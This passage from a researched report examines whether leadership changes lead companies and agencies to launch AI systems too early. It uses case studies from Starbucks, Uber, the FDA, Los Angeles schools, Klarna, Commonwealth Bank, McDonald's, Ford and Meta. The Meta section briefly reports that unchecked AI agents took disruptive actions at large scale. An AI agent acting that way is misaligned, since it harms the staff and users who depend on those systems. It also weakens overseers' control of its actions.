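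Specialist investors were quicker to notice when companies talked about AI without hiring for it. Li found that investment funds focused on AI held more shares in companies that hired AI staff, and that talk without hiring attracted almost no investment from these funds. Funds in general reacted less to empty talk. A leader whose main shareholders understand the technology therefore has less to gain from announcements, and may have to show those shareholders something that works.

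Wen and Guo report a similar pattern among Chinese listed companies from 2018 to mid-2025. Their measure of exaggeration combines the wording of financial reports with an AI model's score for the slides companies showed investors. Companies that exaggerated most had unusually high returns three to six months after disclosure and unusually low returns from six to twelve months. The timing is uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper the fall begins within 180 days. Long-term investors such as social security funds visited companies, recognised some of the exaggeration, and then sold shares.

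Lenders seem to have reacted more mildly. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified Chinese companies that wrote a lot about AI but had few AI patents. These companies used to borrow more cheaply than others. After a national plan made AI a priority in 2021, their borrowing costs rose relative to other companies by at least 0.125 percentage points, or $125,000 a year on a debt of $100 million. Xu and colleagues believe the plan led lenders to check AI claims more carefully. On average, the companies still paid no more to borrow than others did, so exaggeration only lost them an advantage. Patents are a doubtful test of honesty, since a company can use AI widely without inventing any.

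The prospect of an exaggerated claim being corrected within a year should deter many leaders, because most chief executives are still in the job by then. It matters less to a leader who is about to sell shares, or whose board will decide on a new contract within months. The leaders with the most reason to exaggerate are therefore those who need others to think well of them soon, whether or not they are new, as the theory of career concerns would suggest.

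### What companies report in annual filings

Annual reports to the American securities regulator should give a more reliable picture than earnings calls, because the law forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements in them. Yu and colleagues, based at MIT FutureTech and Carnegie Mellon University, took their AI adoption scores for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, from these filings. The scores run from 1 to 5:

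| Score | What the filing describes | Example from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI use, or AI only as a risk or something competitors do | Everest expected AI rules to raise its costs |
| 2 | Exploring AI or preparing for it | Best Buy trained employees to help customers with AI products |
| 3 | AI in particular products or processes, with no stress on financial results | Fiserv used AI for customer service and against fraud |
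| 4 | AI in production, with expected savings or revenue | FedEx used AI to make its operations more efficient |
| 5 | AI at the core of strategy and results | Meta used AI across its products |

In 2025, 21% of companies scored 4 or 5, meaning that they reported using AI in production or building it deeply into their business. Another 18% showed no sign of adopting it, and the remaining 61% or so described something in between. Scores differed widely by industry. About 77% of software and services companies scored 4 or 5, compared with 8% of banks, although another 85% of banks scored 3.

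Across industries, the scores correlated at 0.76 with the Census Bureau's survey of AI use and at 0.87 with 2025 data on which businesses paid for AI products. These comparisons show that the scores rank industries sensibly, but they don't confirm the 21% figure for large companies.

That figure probably understates deployment. Yu and colleagues describe a score of 3 as a pilot, but Fiserv said it already used AI to improve customer service across several products, which is deployment even if the filing gives no financial results. On the other hand, a company can move from 3 to 4 partly by predicting savings, which is a kind of AI talk. Filings can also contain exaggeration, and Ju used annual reports as well as earnings calls to detect AI washing.

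Li found that the share of companies mentioning AI on earnings calls rose from almost none in 2016 to about 20% by mid-2024. This is similar to the figure in the S&P 500 study, but the match doesn't show that companies were doing as much as they said. Li's main sample leaves out technology companies, which score highest in the S&P 500 study, and the two measures cover different years and kinds of statement. To measure the gap between talk and use, researchers would need to compare the same companies' calls and filings from the same year.

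### When only a launch will do

If investors reward announcements alone, a leader can signal without deploying anything, which lowers the risk of premature use. A chief executive who describes an AI strategy, sees the share price rise slightly and then doesn't follow through may mislead investors, but doesn't expose customers to a faulty system. Some of the pressure to look modern probably leads only to announcements like this. Anyone who counted AI announcements under new leaders would then greatly overestimate how often those leaders deploy AI too soon.

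Signaling speeds up deployment when outsiders need a launch, not just talk, to be convinced. This can happen when they have stopped believing announcements. Li found that talk no longer predicts hiring, which gives investors good reason to discount it, and the AI-focused funds already do. Penalties for false AI claims could also bring some launches forward. They make it riskier to claim a system the company doesn't have, but a leader can respond by launching a poor system instead of saying less.

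Outsiders can also demand a launch when they can try the product themselves. If a competitor's app has an AI assistant, customers and journalists will notice that a company's own app has none, and the company can't hide that with a strategy presentation. The incentive to launch is much weaker for a system that checks invoices, because hardly anyone outside the company would know whether it existed.

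Publicly promising a date can create pressure to launch. Before the promise, the leader could delay with little harm. Afterwards, investors see a delay as a sign that something is wrong, so the leader may prefer to launch a weak system. The leader could also meet the date in name only by running a pilot with a few hundred customers and calling it a launch, which would probably be the best outcome for everyone.

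A launch is often poor proof of ability, however. When a company can buy a chatbot and switch it on within weeks, launching is about as easy for a weak company as for a strong one. The difference appears later, in complaints, corrections and lost customers. Independent test results would meet Spence's condition better, because a company with a poor system would have to improve it to get a good result. A leader whose system works could publish such results before launching and gain credit for the testing instead of the launch date.

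In Prendergast and Stole's model, leaders are reluctant to reverse their decisions. This reluctance should be strongest for systems that outsiders can see. Outsiders won't notice if a company retires an invoice checker, but removing a chatbot that the chief executive presented on stage would suggest to investors that the company was less capable than it seemed. The leader may instead quietly reduce the chatbot's role while keeping its name on the website.

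## Which AI launches went wrong soon after a new leader arrived?

At Starbucks and Uber, AI projects went badly wrong within two years of a new chief executive's arrival, but both leaders had inherited the projects. At the FDA and the Los Angeles school district, the new leader personally promoted the system. None of the four cases proves that the previous leader would have launched later. They also can't show how often new leaders launch AI too soon, because a search for examples will find the ones that fit. They do help show where the pressure comes from. At Uber, it came largely from the new leader's own staff.

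| Organisation and new leader | Took office | Launch or expansion | Time in post | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starbucks, Brian Niccol | September 2024 | Stock-counting app in all company-run North American stores, September 2025 | 12 months | Starbucks retired it in May 2026 |
| Uber, Dara Khosrowshahi | August 2017 | Wider road tests, with one operator in most cars instead of two, from about October 2017 | 2 months | Uber suspended testing after a fatal crash in March 2018 |
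| FDA, Marty Makary | April 2025 | Elsa assistant for all staff, June 2025 | 2 months | Still in use in December 2025 |
| Los Angeles schools, Alberto Carvalho | February 2022 | "Ed" chatbot, March 2024 | 25 months | The district switched it off in June 2024 |

### Starbucks: years of testing, then every store

Four Starbucks chief executives in five years blamed lost sales on stores running out of basics such as milk and cup lids, according to *Inside Starbucks' supply struggles*, a Reuters investigation by Cunningham (January 2026). The latest, Brian Niccol, started on 9 September 2024 (Fortune, 2024). He came from outside the company and had previously led turnarounds at the restaurant chains Chipotle and Taco Bell.

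Niccol inherited a possible remedy in Automated Counting, an app that Starbucks had developed with NomadGo, a start-up of about 30 people. A worker held a tablet up to a shelf of milk or syrup, and the app used the camera and laser measurements to identify and count the items. In a later Reuters report, Cunningham says that Starbucks had been testing the app for years before Niccol arrived.

On 3 September 2025, almost a year after Niccol took over, chief technology officer Deb Hall Lefevre announced that thousands of stores were already using the app. Restaurant Dive reported that it would reach every company-run store in North America by the end of the month. There were about 11,300 such stores.

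Lefevre said that stores with the app counted their stock eight times as often, and that staff would have more time for making drinks. GeekWire describes the aim as cutting an hour-long chore to 10 to 12 minutes. If both figures are right, eight quick counts would take 80 to 96 minutes, longer than the single count they replaced, so the app would have given Starbucks fresher data without saving its staff any time.

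#### What Starbucks could have known

NomadGo advertised 99% accuracy in its launch press release, based on controlled tests. If that means the app counted 99 out of 100 products correctly, a store with 100 products would still get one wrong number per count on average. Busy staff counting by hand might do worse. But neither company published an error rate for hand counts or for the app in working stores, so outsiders could not compare the two methods.

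A promotional video from the launch showed the app counting the bottles on either side of a peppermint syrup but missing the syrup itself. One missed bottle is weak evidence of the overall error rate, but anyone at Starbucks who watched the video closely could have seen the mistake before the rollout was complete.

In July 2025 Starbucks also set up a programme called "Starting 5", in which five coffeehouses test innovations before they go national, according to Fortune (2025). Automated Counting was in thousands of stores less than two months later, so it had probably been tested mainly before then and in other stores. Five coffeehouses would in any case be too few to cover the range of fridges, shelves and Wi-Fi connections across 11,300 stores.

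Starbucks was also introducing Smart Queue, which decides the order in which baristas make drinks, and gave better evidence for it. Niccol said it had helped test stores hand over 80% of in-café orders within four minutes, which is a result from real use, measured against a target. Starbucks later said that Automated Counting had improved product availability, but did not say by how much.

#### The pressure on Niccol

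Niccol had made fixing the shortages a main measure of his turnaround, and he told investors that stockouts were unacceptably high. The company's results added similar pressure. American sales fell for six straight quarters, some before he arrived and some after, and the operating margin in North America dropped from 18% to 9.9% in two years, largely because he was spending more on staff. These pressures gave him good reason to want fuller shelves quickly, but they are not evidence that a director or investor asked for this app, or that anyone cut its tests short.

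A smaller technology team may have made the rollout harder. Starbucks cut 1,100 corporate jobs in February 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Starbucks CTO resigned Monday, interim named* (2025). The article cites a source who told Reuters that the cuts hit the IT department particularly hard while an outside contractor took on more of its work.

Santiago Gallino, a professor at the Wharton business school, said that many retailers feel they have to be seen to use AI, and so run systems that aren't yet ready to produce real returns (Rogelberg, 2026, *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*). He was talking about retailers in general, and he praised Starbucks for reversing its decision.

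#### How the app failed

The problems in stores were mostly mundane. Near Seattle, the camera picked up reflections in a steel fridge and counted five cartons of oat milk as ten, according to The Next Web's *Starbucks’ AI tool didn’t die in a pilot*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation. Elsewhere the app confused types of milk and mistook a bin for food. NomadGo had promised that the app would respond even without a network connection, but a store manager in Graham, Texas, lost her count halfway through when the Wi-Fi failed. Her managers had already ruled out counting by hand, so the store was left without a usable figure.

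Carl Addison, a shift supervisor in Washington state, told Rogelberg that stores were delivered too little of a product when the app overcounted it. He also said the app "started off not particularly accurate and got less accurate over time".

One possible reason is that the app had to be retrained for new products. David Greschler, chief executive of its supplier, NomadGo, said that it could need up to six weeks of retraining to recognise seasonal cups or limited-time packaging, and that his developers sometimes heard about new items only when they were already on the shelves. The app might therefore be unable to count a product for the first six weeks of an eight-week run. Starbucks finished its rollout at the end of September, just before the holiday season. People who worked on the app also blamed Starbucks's stock system, which runs on IBM technology from the 1990s and makes it hard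 to move store data quickly.

Starbucks probably launched too early at that scale. It changes its menu every season, so a test in a few hundred stores over a single change of season should have exposed the retraining problem. The long testing period may well have exposed it, in which case managers launched despite knowing about it. Managers in Graham also ruled out hand counts, which made the launch even riskier.

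The damage the app did is harder to estimate. Reuters interviewed ten store workers and managers, a tiny share of the workforce, who described frequent errors, while Starbucks supplied comments from baristas who liked the app. Insiders estimated that the programme may have cost more than $10 million over several years, about a tenth of one per cent of Starbucks' revenue in a single quarter. That estimate may leave out wasted work in stores. If the app's mistakes wasted ten minutes a day in each store, the total would be almost 1,900 hours a day.

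#### Who withdrew it

Starbucks told NomadGo on 3 April 2026 that it was dropping the app, a little over nine weeks after Reuters reported the miscounts. It told its baristas on 18 May. The company at first said only that it wanted all stores to count their stock the same way. A spokesperson later admitted to GeekWire that the tool "fell short".

Starbucks cancelled the app in April but did not announce the decision right away. That same month, analysts at the research firm Morningstar named AI inventory tracking as one reason they expected better profit margins. Delaying such an announcement can leave investors giving a company credit for a system its managers have already abandoned.

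### Did turnover speed up the launch or the withdrawal?

Starbucks changed its chief executive a year before the launch and its technology chief during the rollout, and the two changes could have had opposite effects.

Niccol may have sped up the launch. The app had spent years in testing under his predecessors, then reached every store within 13 months of his arrival, and it served one of his main goals. But an app that has been in testing for years has to be launched or dropped at some point, and his predecessor, Laxman Narasimhan, was also keen on automation and had introduced a machine-learning system that decided how much stock each store should order. Settling the question would require finding the rollout schedule as it stood in the summer of 2024.

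Shortly before the 2025 autumn promotion, Niccol scaled back the automatic ordering system he had inherited from Narasimhan, which had tended to order too little, and gave store managers more control. Some stores then received far too many bacon sandwiches and apple croissants, and one barista in Connecticut threw away three bags of food in a night. In about the same month, Niccol expanded another AI system he had inherited. Together, these decisions look more like the general readiness to make changes that succession research finds in new leaders than a preference for launching AI.

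Lefevre's departure cannot have sped up the launch, because the app was already in thousands of stores. She almost certainly resigned on 22 September 2025. The Next Web gives the date as 29 September, but BNN Bloomberg reported the resignation on the 26th and dated it to the Monday of that week. A company memo said that she planned to retire and that technology priorities were not changing, and the rollout continued after she left.

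Her departure may have brought the withdrawal forward. In December, Starbucks hired Anand Varadarajan, who had run supply chain operations for Amazon's grocery business, and it cancelled the app about four months later. Varadarajan had not backed the launch, so he could recommend ending it without admitting a mistake, like the new chief executives in Mayo and colleagues' recall study. Greschler also blamed the change in leadership, telling Fast Company that "there's nothing you can do when leadership and strategy change", but he did not say which leader he meant.

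However, a supplier has an obvious reason to blame its customer's management rather than its own product. The miscounts were serious enough to explain the withdrawal even without a change of personnel, and Niccol, who had overseen the launch, was still in charge when the company reversed it. He has described his approach as deciding fast and changing course when new information arrives, according to Constellation Research's *For Starbucks, AI returns are behind the scenes*. That approach would explain both the hurried launch and the quick withdrawal.

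Niccol's arrival may therefore have sped up the launch, and the new technology chief may have sped up the withdrawal, but the evidence for both is circumstantial. Starbucks still uses other AI tools, including Smart Queue and an assistant that looks up recipes for baristas, and in October 2026 it was testing more to help them take orders, according to *Starbucks explores AI tools to help baristas as it pushes for growth* (Sunil, 2026).

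### Uber: a smooth ride for the new chief executive

Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Travis Kalanick as Uber's chief executive in August 2017, after running the travel company Expedia. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was already developing self-driving cars. Khosrowshahi considered closing the group but decided it had long-term value, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*.

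Uber's self-driving unit had not yet launched a commercial service but hoped to by mid-2019. It was testing cars on public roads with an employee at the wheel, ready to take over. Although this was a pilot rather than a deployment, pedestrians and other drivers had not agreed to take part, so Uber needed evidence that the tests were safe.

The tests grew quickly in Khosrowshahi's first months. Uber's cars had covered one million test miles by September 2017 and more than three million by March 2018. Around October, Uber also began to put one employee in most cars instead of two. This let the same two people cover twice as many miles, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*. Some employees warned managers that a person alone in the car would find it harder to stay alert. Uber replied that it had made the change slowly and that the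 second employee had been there to record how the car performed, not to keep it safe.

#### Warnings before the crash

Uber was struggling to meet its goal of 13 miles between interventions by the human operator. At 45 miles an hour, a car that just met the goal would need help about every 17 minutes. In California in 2017, General Motors reported more than 1,200 miles per intervention and Waymo, Google's sister company, reported more than 5,500. Companies drive on different roads and count interventions differently, but those differences could hardly explain so large a gap.

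Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit, also warned senior executives about frequent accidents involving the cars, according to *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018). *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) dates the warning to just days before the fatal crash, which left managers little time to act on it, but the poor intervention figures were already months old.

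#### "Dara's ride"

Khosrowshahi was due to take a test ride around April 2018, which staff called "Dara's ride" or "Dara's run". Employees and internal documents indicated that Uber's self-driving unit had turned off emergency braking features partly to impress him, according to Matousek and Bort in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*. Passengers will notice if a self-driving car brakes hard for no reason, as it will if it often detects dangers that aren't there.

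The pressure for a smooth ride may have begun before anyone planned this ride. Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault*, a summary of the same Business Insider investigation, describes pressure on engineers to "tune" the car for a big year-end demonstration. To make the ride smoother, they had to have the car ignore some of what it detected.

These accounts come mostly from unnamed employees of a divided unit, some of whom may have wanted to get back at colleagues. The accounts are still more convincing than most evidence about motives because the reporters also saw documents. Neither the employees nor the reporters said that Khosrowshahi had asked for a smoother ride or known about the braking.

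#### What caused the crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 45 miles an hour and detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 370 feet away. It never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

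The software could identify a person as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. It therefore kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown. By the time it predicted a crash, it could no longer avoid one within Uber's braking limits. Uber had designed the car not to brake hard just to soften an unavoidable impact, and relied on the operator instead. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

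The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their growing complacency, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Other factors it cited were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

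The NTSB's statement of probable cause mentions neither the demonstration ride nor the new chief executive. The agency found that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection and increased the risk. The press accounts offer a motive for part of that decision, but they don't explain why the software couldn't recognise a person crossing mid-block or why nobody noticed that the operator kept looking at her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash even with the braking switched off.

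#### What else could explain it

Uber had reasons to hurry apart from its change of leader, since it was far behind Waymo and wanted a commercial service by 2019. Its engineers also had a good reason to limit hard braking, because a car that stops suddenly for no reason may be hit from behind. Limiting hard braking usually calls for a more alert human operator, but Uber had just halved the number of people in most cars.

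The threat to the unit may also have eased before the crash. ABC15 reports that executives left a meeting only days earlier convinced that Uber should continue with self-driving cars. But the unit had already made its decisions about braking and staffing.

Uber suspended its road tests in Arizona, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto after the crash. Khosrowshahi later told employees "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. Before the tests resumed, Uber made Volvo's safety systems available again and planned to return to two people per car. Some executives wanted to sell the self-driving unit, and Uber sold it to Aurora, a self-driving company, in 2020.

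### Why staff rush to impress a new leader

Uber's staff wanted to impress the new leader, whereas in the incentive models described earlier, the new leader wants to impress a board or investors.

When a new leader takes over, everyone below has to build a reputation again, as a newcomer would. In the Holmstrom example used earlier, a chief executive who has watched an engineering manager for five years would give the next result a weight of only 1/7 in judging the manager. A new chief executive who knows nothing about the manager would give the same result a weight of 1/2. One good demonstration therefore does three and a half times as much for the manager's reputation just after a succession. The effect is smaller if the new leader reads old performance reviews or trusts the predecessor's opinion.

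Managers have even more at stake if the new leader might close their unit, as new chief executives are particularly likely to do. A manager whose project may be cancelled within a year has little reason to worry about faults that will appear in its third year.

A demonstration also tests the wrong things. Suppose, with invented figures, that a self-driving car brakes hard needlessly once every 20 miles on average and meets a real emergency once every 100,000 miles. A ten-mile demonstration ride has about a 39% chance of including at least one needless stop, but only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including an emergency. Making the car less sensitive will almost certainly improve the ride, but a fleet with the same settings will meet about 20 emergencies in two million miles. Most AI demonstrations have the same weakness. In a ten-minute demonstration, a chatbot that always answers confidently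 will impress an executive more than one that often says it doesn't know.

New leaders can cause a premature launch without meaning to. Employees who fear for their jobs may treat a request to see their work as a deadline. The leader then sees a polished system, reasonably concludes that it is nearly ready, and may approve a wider launch. The leader would learn much more from logs of ordinary use than from a demonstration ride.

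Something similar could have happened at Starbucks. Lefevre had joined in 2022, well before Niccol, and the app she launched was meant to fix one of the problems he cared about most. This is a guess based on the timing, whereas Uber employees described the motive themselves.

### Elsa at the FDA

Marty Makary became commissioner of the FDA on 1 April 2025. On 8 May, the agency announced that it had completed a pilot in which its scientists used generative AI to help review applications. Makary told every centre to be using a shared system by 30 June. The FDA launched that system, a writing and research assistant called Elsa, on 2 June and described it as ahead of schedule and under budget.

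There was little public evidence to support a launch on this scale. When it announced the pilot's results, the FDA quoted a scientist who had taken minutes to finish tasks that used to take three days, but it gave no error rate. Errors could matter because, according to the FDA, staff were already using Elsa to summarise reports of side effects and to choose which sites to inspect first.

Makary, the head of the FDA, created public pressure by announcing a launch date, and finishing four weeks early then became an achievement in itself. The agency was also losing about 3,500 staff in cuts announced that March, so those who remained had more work and managers had more reason to want help from AI.

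In July 2025, current and former FDA officials told CNN that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. Staff had to check its answers, which took up some of the time it was meant to save. Makary replied that he had not heard those complaints and that nobody had to use Elsa. The fact that its use was voluntary counts in the FDA's favour, because an optional assistant whose users check its work needs less supporting evidence than a system that makes decisions on its own. The officials complained about unreliable answers but did not identify a drug that the agency had wrongly approved.

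The FDA did not withdraw Elsa. In December 2025 it gave staff more AI tools, which can carry out multistep tasks, and said that more than 70% of staff had used Elsa voluntarily. This suggests that many employees found Elsa helpful for something, but it is not evidence that its answers were accurate.

Makary's arrival very probably affected the timing, since he set the date himself. But the administration that appointed him was pressing all federal agencies to adopt AI faster, and the White House budget office issued instructions to do so in early April 2025. Another commissioner chosen by the same administration might have done much the same. The selection problem therefore applies here too, although a president rather than a board chose the leader.

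### "Ed" in Los Angeles schools

Alberto Carvalho became superintendent of the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the United States, in February 2022. In 2023 the district agreed to pay a start-up called AllHere up to $6 million over five years for a chatbot named Ed. Ed was meant to guide each pupil through grades, attendance and learning materials. Carvalho presented the plan that August and launched Ed on 20 March 2024, starting with about 100 schools.

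Ed launched 25 months after he took office, just outside the two-year limit for early tenure, but the contract and the public promise both came within that limit. A study that recorded only launch dates would therefore attribute Ed to an established leader, although the decisions behind it were made in his second year.

Carvalho had publicly presented Ed as the first system of its kind, which made the project unusually visible. The district wanted to look modern, but it also had a real need, because schools were trying to help pupils catch up after the pandemic. There is much less evidence about internal pressure than in Uber's case, and there are no accounts comparable to those of Uber employees preparing for a ride.

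Ed failed mainly because of its supplier, AllHere. In June 2024, three months after the launch, AllHere put most of its staff on unpaid leave because it was short of money, and the district, which had paid it about $3 million, switched the chatbot off. A former AllHere engineer then told The 74, an education news site, that the chatbot had shared pupils' personal information more widely than the district's rules allowed. If that is right, the system was not ready even while the company was solvent.

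In November 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors. They alleged that the company had claimed revenue of about $3.7 million for 2020 when the true figure was about $11,000. Investors had apparently missed the problem, so it would be unfair to assume that the school district should have caught it. The district could more easily have limited its exposure by checking how the chatbot handled pupils' data and planning for the loss of a small supplier. Because it started with 100 schools instead of all of them, fewer pupils lost the service.

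## What happens under long-serving leaders, and when do new leaders stop AI projects?

Established leaders have also had to reverse AI decisions, so organisations can move too fast without a change of leader. Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Meta made such decisions under chief executives who had been in post for 7 to 22 years. McDonald's and Ford usually appear on the same lists of failures, but both are harder to classify.

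| Organisation and leader | In post since | Launch or plan | Time in post | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna, Sebastian Siemiatkowski | 2005 | Hiring freeze to replace some labour with AI, December 2023 | 18 years | New human agents, May 2025 |
| Commonwealth Bank, Matt Comyn | April 2018 | 45 job cuts linked to a voice bot, July 2025 | 7 years | Cuts withdrawn, August 2025 |
| McDonald's, Chris Kempczinski | November 2019 | Public test of automated ordering, June 2021 | 19 months | Test ended, summer 2024 |
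| Ford, Jim Farley | October 2020 | AI for quality control, date not public | Unknown | 350 experienced engineers hired, about 2023 to 2026 |
| Meta, Mark Zuckerberg | 2004 | Restructuring around AI agents, January 2026 | 22 years | Second wave of cuts cancelled, May 2026 |

### Klarna: more people, but no less AI

Siemiatkowski co-founded Klarna, a Swedish payments company, and has always run it. In December 2023 he stopped hiring anyone but engineers, planning for AI to do some of the work. By May 2024 a chatbot built with OpenAI's technology was helping with two-thirds of customer service requests and doing the work of 700 full-time agents, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profit that year.

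A year later, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality (Fortune, 2025). Klarna would start hiring people for customer service again. Most later articles, including those that call this a reversal on AI, rely on that one interview.

PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a pilot in which the new agents would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna already used through outside contractors. They were not replacing the chatbot. Klarna told Fortune that it still put AI first and, apart from hiring the new freelance agents, still did not replace employees who left. *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that Siemiatkowski also denied that he had turned against AI.

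Klarna therefore reversed part of its staffing policy and kept the system. Siemiatkowski's admission is still good evidence of a hasty decision, because he criticised how the company had judged the change, not only the result. Wage savings appear in the next month's accounts, but poor service may take much longer to drive customers away.

Klarna's founder was in his nineteenth year leading the company, so the pressure on him did not come from being new. Klarna was cutting costs before selling shares to the public for the first time, and a company in that position has an unusually strong reason to impress investors. A newly appointed chief executive might have felt the same pressure.

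### Commonwealth Bank: 45 jobs and 2,000 calls

Matt Comyn had led Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, for seven years when the bank announced in July 2025 that it would cut 90 jobs. It linked 45 of those cuts to a new voice bot on its customer enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.

The bank told the Finance Sector Union that the bot was already reducing calls to staff, but union members said that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones (Finance Sector Union, *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*). The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. On 21 August the bank confirmed to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that it had been wrong to call the 45 jobs redundant.

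The bank had expected the bot to remove 2,000 calls a week, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025). That is about 44 calls a week for each of the 45 jobs, or 9 per working day, which allows 50 minutes per call in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Unless the bank was also counting on other savings, the forecast would hardly have justified the cuts even if it had come true.

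This small case is one of the clearer examples of a decision made without enough evidence, because the bank could have counted the calls before it announced the job cuts. Comyn apologised and let the affected staff choose between staying and taking voluntary redundancy, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), a summary of an Australian Financial Review report.

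Later retellings made the failure sound worse. The American Bazaar's *Companies reverse AI-driven layoffs as human workers return* (2026), which summarises a CNBC article, says that the bot struggled with customers' questions and that this drove up the number of calls. The bank and the union agreed there were more calls than the bank had allowed for, but neither said the bot had caused the extra calls.

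### McDonald's: a pilot that stayed a pilot

McDonald's bought Apprente, which made voice-ordering technology, in September 2019, two months before Chris Kempczinski became chief executive. In June 2021 Kempczinski told investors that about ten restaurants near Chicago were testing automated drive-through ordering. The system could take about four-fifths of orders and was about 85% accurate, according to *McDonald’s tests automated drive-thru order-taking in Chicago area* (Ruggless, 2021).

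At that accuracy, roughly one order in seven goes wrong. Kempczinski acknowledged that the system was not ready, and said it was a "big leap" from 10 restaurants to 14,000, with their different menus, promotions, dialects and weather. He expected voice ordering within five years, but not "in the next year or so", according to Nation's Restaurant News.

The test, by then a partnership with IBM, grew to more than 100 restaurants (Fortune, 2024), under 1% of the American total. Customers posted videos of its mistakes. In one, the system appears to add chicken nuggets to an order repeatedly while the customers ask it to stop. CNBC's sources said the system had trouble with accents and dialects, one of the difficulties Kempczinski had named three years earlier. In June 2024 McDonald's told franchisees it would switch the system off by 26 July, according to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test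 run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*. McDonald's would not comment on accuracy, while IBM called its technology fast and accurate.

McDonald's ran a large pilot, testing the system on paying customers in a hundred restaurants over three years. But it kept the system to a small share of its restaurants, did not extend it when the results disappointed, and then ended it, as a company running a pilot should. Testing in public is not a good enough reason to count the pilot as a premature deployment.

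McDonald's tried again with Google. Its new system, ArchIQ, had handled one million transactions at five test locations by June 2026, five years almost to the week after Kempczinski's forecast, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Fired Its AI. Now It’s Back With Google’s* (2026). In September the company announced a rollout across its restaurants, starting in the United States in 2027. Besides taking orders, the system tracks stock and weighs bags before they leave the window (PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026)). A million transactions are enough to find a fault that affects one order in 10,000, but five locations are far too few to cover the range of accents that caused problems for the first system. Whether McDonald's finds such problems before the rollout depends largely on how many more restaurants try ArchIQ first.

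### Ford: when did the AI launch?

Ford hired 350 engineers over three years, including people from its suppliers as well as former employees, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). They train junior staff, review designs every week and reprogram AI tools that were not working well. Many articles in June 2026 said that Ford had rehired these engineers because its AI had failed, but the fuller accounts differ from this on almost every point.

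Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, admitted that the company had mistakenly thought it could get a high-quality product "by just introducing artificial intelligence" and feeding in its design requirements (Quartz (2026)). Some of Ford's most experienced engineers had left before anyone used their knowledge to train the AI systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*. Neither account says Ford dismissed them to make way for AI.

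Ford still relies on AI for quality control. One system, which uses smartphone cameras to check hoses and electrical connections, runs in 33 plants. In one year, Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality. The engineers and the AI may both have contributed, but nobody has published figures that separate their effects.

Ford cannot be classed as a new-leader or an established-leader case without a launch date for its AI tools. Jim Farley took over in October 2020. The hiring began in about 2023, so the tools had presumably disappointed by then. Ford could have introduced them under Farley's predecessor, in Farley's first two years, or slightly later.

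### Meta: half a plan cancelled

In January 2026 Mark Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up Project OT (Organisation Transformation), a plan for AI agents to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, with smaller teams supervising the agents. Katie Paul's Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), draws on internal documents that describe two waves of layoffs, in May and November. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%.

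Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave of layoffs on the night of 19 May. The May layoffs went ahead the next morning, and Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its staff, so headlines about an abandoned plan are only partly right. Some teams lost 30% to 40% of their people, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers.

Evidence had been growing that the agents were not good enough. Meta's infrastructure teams flagged reliability problems in March, and according to an internal post in April, unchecked agents were taking disruptive actions on a large scale. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* summarises figures for the previous year that the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, gave in June. Changes to the code of internal platforms had risen 220%, but new or improved features for users had risen only 36%, so the number of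 features per code change had fallen by more than half. Serious technical and security incidents had risen 40%.

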